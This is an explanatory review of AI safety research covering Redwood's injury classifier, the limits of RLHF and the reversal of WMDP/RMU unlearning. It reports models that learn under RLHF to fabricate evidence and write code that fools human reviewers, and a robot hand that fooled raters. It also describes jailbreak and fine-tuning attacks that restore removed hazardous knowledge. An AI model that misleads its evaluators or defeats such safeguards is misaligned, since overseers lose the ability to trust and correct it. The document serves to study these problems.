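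In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and other techniques on harder datasets. Some of these include normative claims, which have no factual answer, so a probe should stay near 0.5, but the CCS loss penalises this. They compared the unsupervised probes with a random probe as the floor and a probe trained on labels as the ceiling, and found no technique reliable on the harder datasets.

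## Redwood Research's injury classifier and the public correction of its tone

Burns published his caveats a week after his paper, and many readers missed them. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory founded in 2021, was much blunter in correcting the impression left by its first big project. In May 2022 it presented a system for writing stories without injuries as progress towards preventing AI systems from deceiving their developers. In September it published a second post conceding that the results were weak. No rival team had refuted the method by then, although a commenter had asked whether it worked.

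Redwood Research wanted to build a system that, as far as its developers could tell, never wrote a sentence in which someone gets hurt. The task stood in for what Redwood calls high-stakes reliability, where even one failure is too many. Most alignment methods improve a model's average behaviour, which is not enough if a single action could be catastrophic. Redwood was especially worried about a model that behaves well throughout training and then acts against its developers in a rare situation that training didn't cover. Injuries made a convenient mock catastrophe because people can easily recognise an injury but can't write a formula for one.

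### The task and the training

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, describes a system that receives three sentences from a story and adds a fourth. A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction proposes completions. A smaller model, the classifier, estimates the probability that each completion introduces an injury, and the system discards any completion that scores above a threshold. Injuries include illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. The failure that matters is the classifier letting through a completion that introduces an injury.

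Redwood first trained a baseline classifier on about 166,000 story snippets labelled by contractors. It then used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that a model gets wrong and the developers train the model on them. In the first of three rounds, contractors wrote the failures by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those failures to produce more. In the third, Redwood gave the contractors a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they would lower the score.

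In one worked example, a character expects to search "over a hundred bodies", and the classifier scored the sentence at 0.67. After 23 minutes of substitutions, the sentence mentioned "a hundred mummified rotting bodies" and scored 0.002. Most research on fooling image classifiers lets the attacker make only small changes to a picture, but Redwood's contractors could write whatever they liked, including sentences the story model would never have proposed.

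### What the numbers measured

Without a filter, about 2.5% of the completions contained an injury. According to the May post, filtering with the baseline classifier cut this to 0.003% before any adversarial training. The threshold was very strict. The system discarded every completion that the classifier gave more than about a 0.17% chance of being injurious, which was over half of what the story model proposed. Raters hardly noticed a difference in quality, preferring the unfiltered completions only about 51% of the time. This is a useful finding about filtering stories, but only later changes can be attributed to adversarial training.

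| Measure | Baseline classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious completions let through (May post) | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 (conference paper) | 2 | 2 |
| Contractor time per failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Contractor time per failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Severity of the failures found with the tool, from 1 to 10 | 6.0 (± 1.1) | 4.6 (± 1.1) |

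The May post warned that the error bars on 0.003% and 0.002% were large, and in the conference paper the difference disappears. Each classifier missed two injurious snippets in a test set of 100,033, and one of those snippets was the same for both. After adversarial training, the new classifier caught a line about a character who had died, which the earlier one had missed. But it let through a line about a man who "didn't look so good", which the researchers thought might only mean that he had been drunk. Each classifier accepted roughly 73,000 snippets, so two failures is a rate of 0.0027%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0003% to 0.01%.

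A random sample is also a poor test of the worst case, because it mostly contains ordinary stories. The time contractors needed to find a failure is better evidence, and it roughly doubled both with and without the tool. That is a real improvement against the kinds of attack used in training, but it is far from a system in which nobody can find a failure. The failures also seemed somewhat milder, though this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier, and the error bars overlap.

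Soon after the May post appeared, a commenter asked whether the project had actually worked. The commenter had hoped for an approach that made failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, and thought a doubling was almost no change. An author replied that they wished the post had said more about this. The author thought the team had made some real progress on defence but more on attack, and still considered the classifier quite robust by the standards of machine learning. They guessed that someone without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure. The commenter still credited the project with cutting failures on random samples by about three orders of magnitude, which suggests that readers could easily mistake the threshold's effect for that of the training.

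The May post also made the rewriting tool look better than it was. It compared the cost of finding a failure by labelling random completions, about $10,000, with the $8 it cost a contractor using the tool. Another commenter pointed out that the fair comparison was with contractors who didn't have the tool. Redwood then ran that experiment and found that the tool made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, whereas the author who answered the first commenter had informally guessed about ten times. Redwood still expected the tool to help more with severe failures, which its own researchers had found much easier to construct with the tool.

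### The September follow-up

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* begins with the project's original aim and says that the team fell well short of it. Adversarial training had not reduced failures on random samples or eliminated the most severe ones. The team wrote, "We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished." They also added a header to the May post, saying that its tone had been too positive for somewhat weak results and linking to the follow-up. In a second note further down, they said they no longer fully supported some of the post's conceptual arguments.

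The follow-up included new evidence against the classifier. A researcher using the rewriting tool took about 40 minutes to produce a completion beginning "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", which the classifier scored as 0.10% likely to be injurious, low enough to pass even the strict threshold. The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. With a detection threshold of 50%, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as safe, although contractors had labelled most rewrites of this kind injurious.

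Redwood Research also cast doubt on the doubling, because the team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the final round of examples. A classifier that has learned to detect those tricks will take longer to fool, but it may be no better at recognising injuries.

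Ziegler and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and as an initial project, so Redwood could have answered its critics by pointing out that the paper had never promised a solution. That reply would have been accurate, but it would also have narrowed the claim. Instead, Redwood restated the more ambitious aim in its follow-up and judged the project against it. A later commenter praised the team for not doubling down and thought Redwood had not made a similar mistake since.

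### Whether it was a negative result

In the follow-up, Redwood Research wrote that it did not think the project had demonstrated a negative result, because poor choices in the training process could explain the failure. The team still considered adversarial training one of the most promising routes to high-stakes reliability. It did accept the weaker negative conclusion that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily in a difficult setting "while making lots of mistakes".

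There is a good case that this caution was fair. A classifier that has barely learned from its adversarial examples is a poor test of what learning from them can achieve. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and its last round of training used about 4,900 tool-assisted examples. Contractors were told to push its score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they wrote borderline cases, and the team never trained on failures as blatant as the exploding eyes. Even before the follow-up, the author who answered the May comment had blamed the classifier's limited ability. The team also listed specific, testable changes that might have helped, including paying for more severe failures and retraining after every small batch.

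The less charitable reading is that Redwood was protecting its agenda. Adversarial training was its first research focus, and the team believed that success would have been the first demonstration of its kind. If success would have been strong evidence for the approach, failure must be at least some evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a project run this way was to succeed if the approach is sound. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that adversarial training can achieve this kind of reliability, and that the project was certain to fail if it can't. If a sound approach would have given the project a 20% chance of success, the failure should lower their confidence to about 44%. If it would have given an 80% chance, their confidence should fall to about 17%. By stressing its own mistakes, the team was in effect arguing that the project had a low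 chance of success even if the approach is sound, and so that the failure should lower confidence only slightly.

Evidence from outside the project supports a larger correction. An anonymous critique of Redwood, published in March 2023, called the failure wholly unsurprising because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to defend image classifiers against much more restricted attackers. It said that a more thorough literature review could have saved considerable time and money, and that better training choices would probably not have been enough without some major new insight. The critique was written after the result was known, but most of the research it cited was available when the project began.

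The team's reservation seems right, because one badly trained classifier can't show that adversarial training is hopeless. But it would have been more convincing if they had also said how much less confident the failure made them, or what result from a better-run project would have changed their minds. Retraining the classifier with the recommended changes would have tested whether poor training was to blame.

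The proposed change of task makes this harder to judge. Redwood Research argued that the classifier could fail just by not understanding a story, whereas the catastrophes that worried the team, such as hacking into a data centre and feeding its operators false data, require skill. A capable model with the right incentives could avoid those catastrophes by not attempting them. The team therefore suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the story model itself, so that a failure would require some competence. The new task may well be a better analogy for the real problem, but success on it wouldn't show that the original task had been achievable.

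### Whether the paper changed too

Ziegler and colleagues revised the paper in the same direction as the blog post, but less openly. The abstract of the May preprint reported the fall from about 2.4% to 0.003%. They left that figure out of the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract instead reports the doubling in contractor time, both with and without the tool, which is a much better summary of what adversarial training did. They concede in the introduction that the training "did not eliminate failures completely", and they include in an appendix a severe failure that took a researcher about an hour to find.

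The conference version does not mention that Redwood had publicly corrected its account of the same project. Its main text also omits the finding that the classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. In an early preprint, the team wrote that they ultimately wanted to make it infeasible to find any failures. The conference version mentions this goal only briefly, in its discussion of related work, so readers are less likely to compare the doubling with that goal.

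After the revision, Ziegler and colleagues still list among their main contributions the broad claim that strict thresholds enable "a high degree of worst-case reliability" on this task. But the evidence for the thresholds comes from random samples, which measure how the classifier handles ordinary stories. In the worst case, a contractor with the tool could find a failure in under half an hour. The conference paper's numbers are accurate, but someone who read only that paper would come away with a more favourable impression than Redwood's own blog gave.

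### What happened to the research

Redwood planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically, which would be much faster than using contractors. The team wanted to know, for example, whether training against weak attacks protects a model from strong ones, and how often the model needs updating. When a commenter asked why the team wasn't fixing the injury classifier instead, an author replied that this would basically mean starting from scratch and that they could learn faster from toy problems.

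By March 2023, according to the same critique, Redwood had largely dropped adversarial training for interpretability and was already moving away from that too. Its best-known later work is on AI control, which assumes a model may be trying to cause harm and looks for ways to limit the damage. Redwood doesn't appear to have rerun the injury project with the changes it recommended, so its explanation for the failure remains plausible but untested.

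## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a baseline

Redwood's classifier remained a research project, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the usual way to turn a raw language model into a usable chatbot. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. In RLHF, the reward is a prediction of what people will approve of. Critics object that people also approve of things that are wrong, and supporters answer that RLHF was only ever a basic first step. The record mostly supports that answer, although in 2017 supporters described RLHF as a first step towards something a little different.

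### How RLHF works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the method with simulated robots and Atari games. People watch two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system, known as the policy, to earn higher scores from the reward model. All three processes run at once, so people keep judging the policy's latest behaviour. With a chatbot, people compare written answers instead of clips.

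The reward model turns scores into predicted choices with this formula, where r₁ and r₂ are the total scores of the two clips:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is attractive mainly because people only have to recognise good behaviour. It isn't clear how to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

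Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random mistakes cancel out over many comparisons, but mistakes that raters share do not. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. The formula fits their choices best when the wrong answer scores about 0.85 points higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Hiring twice as many raters would only make that estimate more precise. The policy then learns to write more answers like the wrong one, because no step compares an answer with the truth. A capable model might still generalise correctly despite its raters' mistakes, which is the hope behind weak-to-strong training, but RLHF does not ensure this.

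Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example that resembles the thief's picture in front of the vault camera. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and raters judged its attempts from flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference.

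### What its proponents claimed, and when

From the start, researchers described reinforcement learning from human feedback as a step towards larger goals. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that successfully communicating human objectives to AI systems would be "a significant step towards" addressing worries about misalignment, and they called their own result a step towards practical applications in complex real-world tasks. But the obstacle they had in mind was that earlier methods needed far too much human time, and their main achievement was to cut that time by a factor of about a thousand. They warned that a policy can exploit a reward model if people stop supplying new comparisons. One Pong player trained without new comparisons learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The paper's main text does not consider that a policy might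 learn to fool the people themselves.

In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* made that warning explicit. It says that RLHF has "a fundamental limitation" in that it assumes people can accurately evaluate what the AI system is doing. Jan Leike and his two co-authors added that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. They did not expect RLHF to be sufficient to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), but called it "a core building block" for the proposals they found most promising, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. They had thus conceded the central point of Casper and colleagues' survey eleven months before it was published.

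OpenAI was bolder about its products in the same post, calling RLHF its main technique for aligning its deployed models. It reported that people preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, to an ordinary model 100 times its size. RLHF optimises for people's preferences, so this result shows that the training worked, but "aligning" suggests more than being liked. A few lines later, OpenAI wrote that InstructGPT was quite far from fully aligned and not always truthful. A customer who had heard only that OpenAI aligned its models with human feedback would have missed that caveat. The bigger claim may have come more from companies' use of RLHF than from anyone's wording. By mid-2023, according to Casper and colleagues, RLHF was the primary strategy for fine-tuning large language models before release, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using it.

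Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work and later co-wrote the ELK report, gave the fullest version of the narrow claim in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems without first implementing "basic solutions". He had expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble, because evaluating consequences is hard and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. He wanted to remove that obstacle so that people would work on more interesting ones.

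Christiano gave this account of his motives several years later, in reply to people who thought RLHF research had done harm. The fullest version of the "basic solution" defence therefore came after some of the criticism, though before the survey and the experiments that followed. There is good reason to believe his account, because by 2018 he had published a proposal for iterated amplification, one of the methods he says RLHF was meant to prepare for. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined result.

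### The evidence against the broad claim

The broad claim is that RLHF makes a model's answers good, not merely well liked. Casper and colleagues reviewed more than 250 papers and divided the problems they found into tractable ones, which better RLHF could solve, and fundamental ones, which call for a different method or extra safeguards. They class people's inability to judge difficult work as fundamental. In one study they cite, evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries despite having unlimited time. Casper and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two categories is not sharp. If an AI assistant helps the raters, as OpenAI planned, whether the result is improved RLHF or its successor is partly a matter of taste.

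Casper and colleagues note that RLHF is both a basic technique for studying alignment and a practical way to align deployed systems, and they criticize the practical use. Calling RLHF a baseline defends it only as a research technique, so it does not answer most of the survey's criticisms.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on misled raters, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They credit the underlying worry to a 2019 essay by Christiano, which appeared three years before OpenAI's warning. They trained two small language models with a reward meant to imitate human judgement. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs. They then paid 35 people to check the answers and 10 students to check the programs. The evaluators had three minutes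 for each answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. The general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and the task-specific one learned from people who had judged similar arguments. The reward for programs used no human ratings. It was based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

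| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluators' first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes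 misled people far less often. They also point out that companies use crowdsourced ratings to advertise their models, so customers may mistake higher approval for better quality.

These numbers now need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, or word fragments, when the average passage had about 5,000. They estimate that this made 86 to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. They are not defending RLHF in general, and Carroll co-wrote the 2023 survey.

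Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward setting with a newer model, gave both networks the whole passage, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the passage again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain the original result. The critics retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming result seems more robust. The code cut off about a third of the task descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if its flaws explained most of the effect there.

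Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check a long text. They described the work as a model organism, a system built to display a failure so that researchers can study it, and they stand by their conclusions. But their paper had contrasted the work with studies that induce bad behaviour deliberately, and had stressed that the behaviour they found emerged under standard training. So the critics of RLHF have narrowed a claim too, from "ordinary RLHF makes models misleading" to "RLHF with a badly informed reward model can". The narrower claim is an existence proof. Together with the argument about shared mistakes, which nobody in this dispute rejects, it refutes the idea that human approval guarantees correctness, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF goes wrong this way.

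### Whether the label excused capabilities work

Some critics accept that RLHF was a first step but object to its consequences. One commenter on Christiano's 2023 post argued that RLHF was more or less the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated the effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. On this view, calling the work basic alignment research let safety-minded people develop the technique that made language models commercially successful.

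Christiano answered that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because training on examples of good dialogue works nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT attracted attention mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, which they would have done by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. When it became clear that the commenter was counting $10 billion out of a yearly total of $200 to $500 billion, Christiano was probably happy to accept the figure. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the commenter's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved so badly in public that the commenter called it economically unviable. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as some suspected, its behavior is evidence that RLHF was worth more commercially than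 Christiano thought.

The commenter also noticed that people defending RLHF research tended to make two arguments that seem to conflict. They said that it was valuable because it might not otherwise have happened, and that it did no harm because someone would have done it anyway. Both can be true if getting RLHF a few years early helps safety research more than it helps products, but that claim needs its own argument. Christiano wrote that people should reject any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and that each project needs a case that it addresses an important failure.

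A baseline is supposed to lead to something better, and RLHF's record on this is weaker. Christiano conceded that the most compelling argument against the early work's impact was that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models of GPT-3's generation, so researchers could have waited. He had expected the methods to become interesting on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. In October 2025, Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, still knew of no leading system trained by iterated amplification and no highly capable general system that incorporated debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. When Casper and colleagues announced their survey, they quoted Christiano's phrase "basic solution" and did not dispute that this had been the intention. They complained that RLHF had undergone a sort of "capabilities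 capture" instead of serving as a stepping stone.

### One layer among several

A related fallback is to argue that RLHF doesn't have to be reliable because it is only one layer of protection. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and nuclear plants depend on it. An accident happens only if every layer fails at once. Supporters of other methods make the same argument. According to Dung and Mai, Neel Nanda, who announced Google DeepMind's change of direction on interpretability, has argued that interpretability too is best seen as one layer in such a strategy.

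How much a second layer helps depends on when it fails. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of dangerous outputs. If their failures are independent, both miss the same output 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss it 10% of the time and the second layer adds nothing. In between, with a correlation of ρ between the failures, the joint rate is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

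so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, much closer to one layer than to two independent ones. Dung and Mai make the same point with ten layers. If each fails 10% of the time independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the failures coincide perfectly, the rate is still 10%. That is ten times worse than a single layer that fails 1% of the time.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They judge RLHF vulnerable to five:

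- The model's abilities outgrow what people can evaluate.
- The model pretends to be aligned during training.
- Further training on a narrow bad task makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Checking a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- The model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

In Dung and Mai's table, RLHF shares all five of its failure modes with the two techniques that are easiest to add to it, weak-to-strong training and a variant of RLHF that uses feedback from an AI system. Debate shares four of the five. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations, shares only two, so it should make a better second layer. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception, but they suggest in the text that the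 AI helpers might deceive. Still, the overlap between RLHF and the two easiest additions is hard to dismiss, because all three learn from someone's judgement of the model's output.

Layers can also weaken one another. A company might use RLHF and then have people review the model's programs before anyone runs them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, human reviewers approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% afterwards. If that result holds up, RLHF made the review less reliable, and anyone who had measured the reviewers' reliability on the original model would have greatly overestimated it for the trained one.

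Calling RLHF "one layer among several" is a weaker claim than calling it "sufficient", but it still implies that RLHF catches a useful share of the failures that the other layers miss. Researchers could measure that share. Without such a measurement, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, since almost any technique that sometimes works could count as a layer.

Dung and Mai report that by 2025 OpenAI listed defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, as a core principle of its approach to safety, and that Google DeepMind appealed to it when discussing misuse. They describe RLHF as a default part of training for many language models, so it was still widely used even though the claims for it had narrowed. In 2026 Anthropic still had a team for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on work that people can't easily judge. OpenAI had described the same problem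 in 2022. As of October 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study dedicated to which alignment techniques fail together.

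## Unlearning after fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

RLHF changes what a model tends to say, so a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a weapon while still knowing how. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge without harming the model's other abilities. If it works, an attacker gains nothing by tricking the model into answering. In March 2024, a large team released a test of dangerous knowledge and an unlearning method, and said that such methods remove the knowledge altogether. By October, two other groups had recovered most of what the team's method had supposedly removed.

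The dispute is mostly about the word "remove". It can mean that the model no longer gives the information, or that its weights no longer contain it. The team mainly measured whether the model gave the information, but often wrote as if the weights no longer contained it.

### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but leave out the most sensitive details. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A good unlearning method should lower a model's WMDP score towards 25% without lowering its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

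Their own method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes a model on two collections of text. The forget set contains biology papers and passages about hacking that are related to the questions. The retain set contains Wikipedia articles. Each has its own loss:

L_forget = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain set

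L = L_forget + α × L_retain

M(t) is the model's activations at one chosen layer on token t, and M₀(t) is the original model's activations at the same point. The direction u is random but fixed throughout training. The number c sets how far along u the activations should go, and α sets the weight of the retain loss.

The forget loss is zero when every token of hazardous text produces the same activations, c·u. The later layers then receive no information about the text, and the model tends to write gibberish. The retain loss is zero when the model processes Wikipedia as it did before. Neither loss measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights. RMU also changes only three layers, so most of the network stays the same.

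| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

By this measure, RMU was much better than the other methods. On Zephyr, three earlier methods lowered the model's MMLU score by 7 to 17 points and still left its biology score at 43.8% or higher. RMU's effect also carried over to 122 biology questions that the team had considered too sensitive to publish. But RMU was imprecise, and it also greatly reduced the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were less sure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to general ability.

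### What the team said it had removed

Li and colleagues knew that a low score doesn't prove knowledge is gone. They cited Burns's paper on CCS for the point that a model may contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs, and they trained probes on the activations of models treated with RMU. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. The team concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

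They also tried a standard automated jailbreak, which searches for text that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. They ran it on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It worked on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Soon afterward, though, they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. Someone could therefore quote the paper for either the broad claim or the narrow one.

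The publicity was less ambiguous. The announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, contrasted unlearning with safeguards that teach a model to refuse, and said that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". It described CUT, the project's first method, which RMU soon replaced. TIME's *Researchers Develop New Technique to Wipe Dangerous Knowledge From AI Systems* made about as strong a claim in its headline and called the procedure a "mind wipe". The project's code page, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *The WMDP Benchmark*, says only that RMU "reduces LLM performance on WMDP", which is what the team had measured. That wording is undated, so it could be an early caveat or a later retreat.

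The most important limit applies to models with public weights, which anyone can download and fine-tune. The launch issue of the Center's newsletter, *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, stated that fine-tuning can recover the knowledge and that CUT "does not mitigate risks from open-source models". This is based on an experiment in an appendix to the paper, where fine-tuning on cybersecurity text brought back a model's score on the cybersecurity questions.

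The paper's discussion says that unlearning on WMDP mitigates risk for both closed-source and open-source models, but two paragraphs later it says that unlearning does not address relearning in open-source models. Both statements can be true if unlearning makes open models safer only as downloaded. For closed models, Li and colleagues argued more convincingly that a company that lets customers fine-tune its model can apply unlearning afterwards, just before the model goes into service. They therefore left fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model.

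### The scores come back

In July 2024, Arditi and Chughtai's *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* described RMU as two mechanisms. The shallow one fills the model's activations with junk on hazardous topics. Removing the junk restored much of the knowledge but not all of it, so they inferred a deeper mechanism as well.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered the rest of the knowledge. They compared RMU on Zephyr-7B with another unlearning method, negative preference optimization (NPO), and with ordinary refusal training. They consider unlearning to have failed if any method recovers substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little to do with the removed knowledge. To claim that unlearning succeeded is therefore to claim that no such method exists.

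| Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard in place | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Best recovery without changing the weights | 64.7% | 46.0% | 50.7% |
| After brief fine-tuning on text outside the forget set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The original model scored 64.4%, so the RMU model recovered its full score without any training. On this evidence, RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training, the kind of safeguard it was supposed to improve on. NPO was the most resistant to reversal, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points, compared with 1 for RMU. More fine-tuning on the same kind of text fully reversed all three.

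Łucki and colleagues also explained why RMU had done so well in the original jailbreak test. The noise that RMU adds to the activations disrupts the standard search, so the search can fail even when the knowledge is still there. The 2,500 failed steps were therefore evidence about that one attack, not about what the model knew. When they redesigned the search with unlearning in mind, RMU's score rose to 53.9%. Testing a defence with attacks designed for it is called adaptive evaluation.

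The attackers could get these numbers without ending up with a useful assistant, because WMDP scoring takes whichever of the four options the model rates most likely. A model can pick the right letter while its written answers remain gibberish. The redesigned jailbreak sometimes restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed attackers had full access to the weights, which RMU's developers had not assumed, and that those developers had already reported RMU's weakness to fine-tuning.

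### Hidden facts and deleted facts

If an unlearned model scores higher after fine-tuning, it could have learned the material again from the new training. A model that had never known any biology would also improve after training on biology papers. The speed of recovery doesn't settle the question, because it's hard to say how quickly a model without the knowledge would have learned it. Łucki and colleagues largely avoid this objection by using attacks that involve no training, but their fine-tuning text included general biology, which might have helped a little.

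Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built their test around this objection. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer (1948), then the weights afterwards should be no different, on average, from what they would have been had the answer been 1949. In symbols, where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the answer,

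I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The I stands for mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about the other.

Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use an experiment. They collect facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of various twentieth-century events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then train the model on 628 of the facts and test it on the remaining 157. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when an unrelated event happened, so if unlearning deleted the facts, the score on the 157 should stay close to guessing. If unlearning left the facts in the model and only suppressed their use, training on some of them may undo the suppression for all of them, which would raise the score on the 157 too.

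They also checked that this training doesn't leak answers. They invented people with random birth years and ran the same procedure on a model that had never seen any of them. The best score it reached was 31.2%, little better than guessing. For the other facts, independence is less certain, so Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions from WMDP and grouped MMLU subjects to keep related ones together. They also compare each unlearned model with the original model after the same training:

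recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after training) / (original model's accuracy after training)

Any general benefit from the training raises both numbers. Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on facts the model had learned in its original training, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

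That figure slightly overstates the critics' case, because correct guesses count towards it. If the original model scored 80% after training, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. The unlearned model would therefore have recovered about 83% of the difference between guessing and the original score, which is still most of it.

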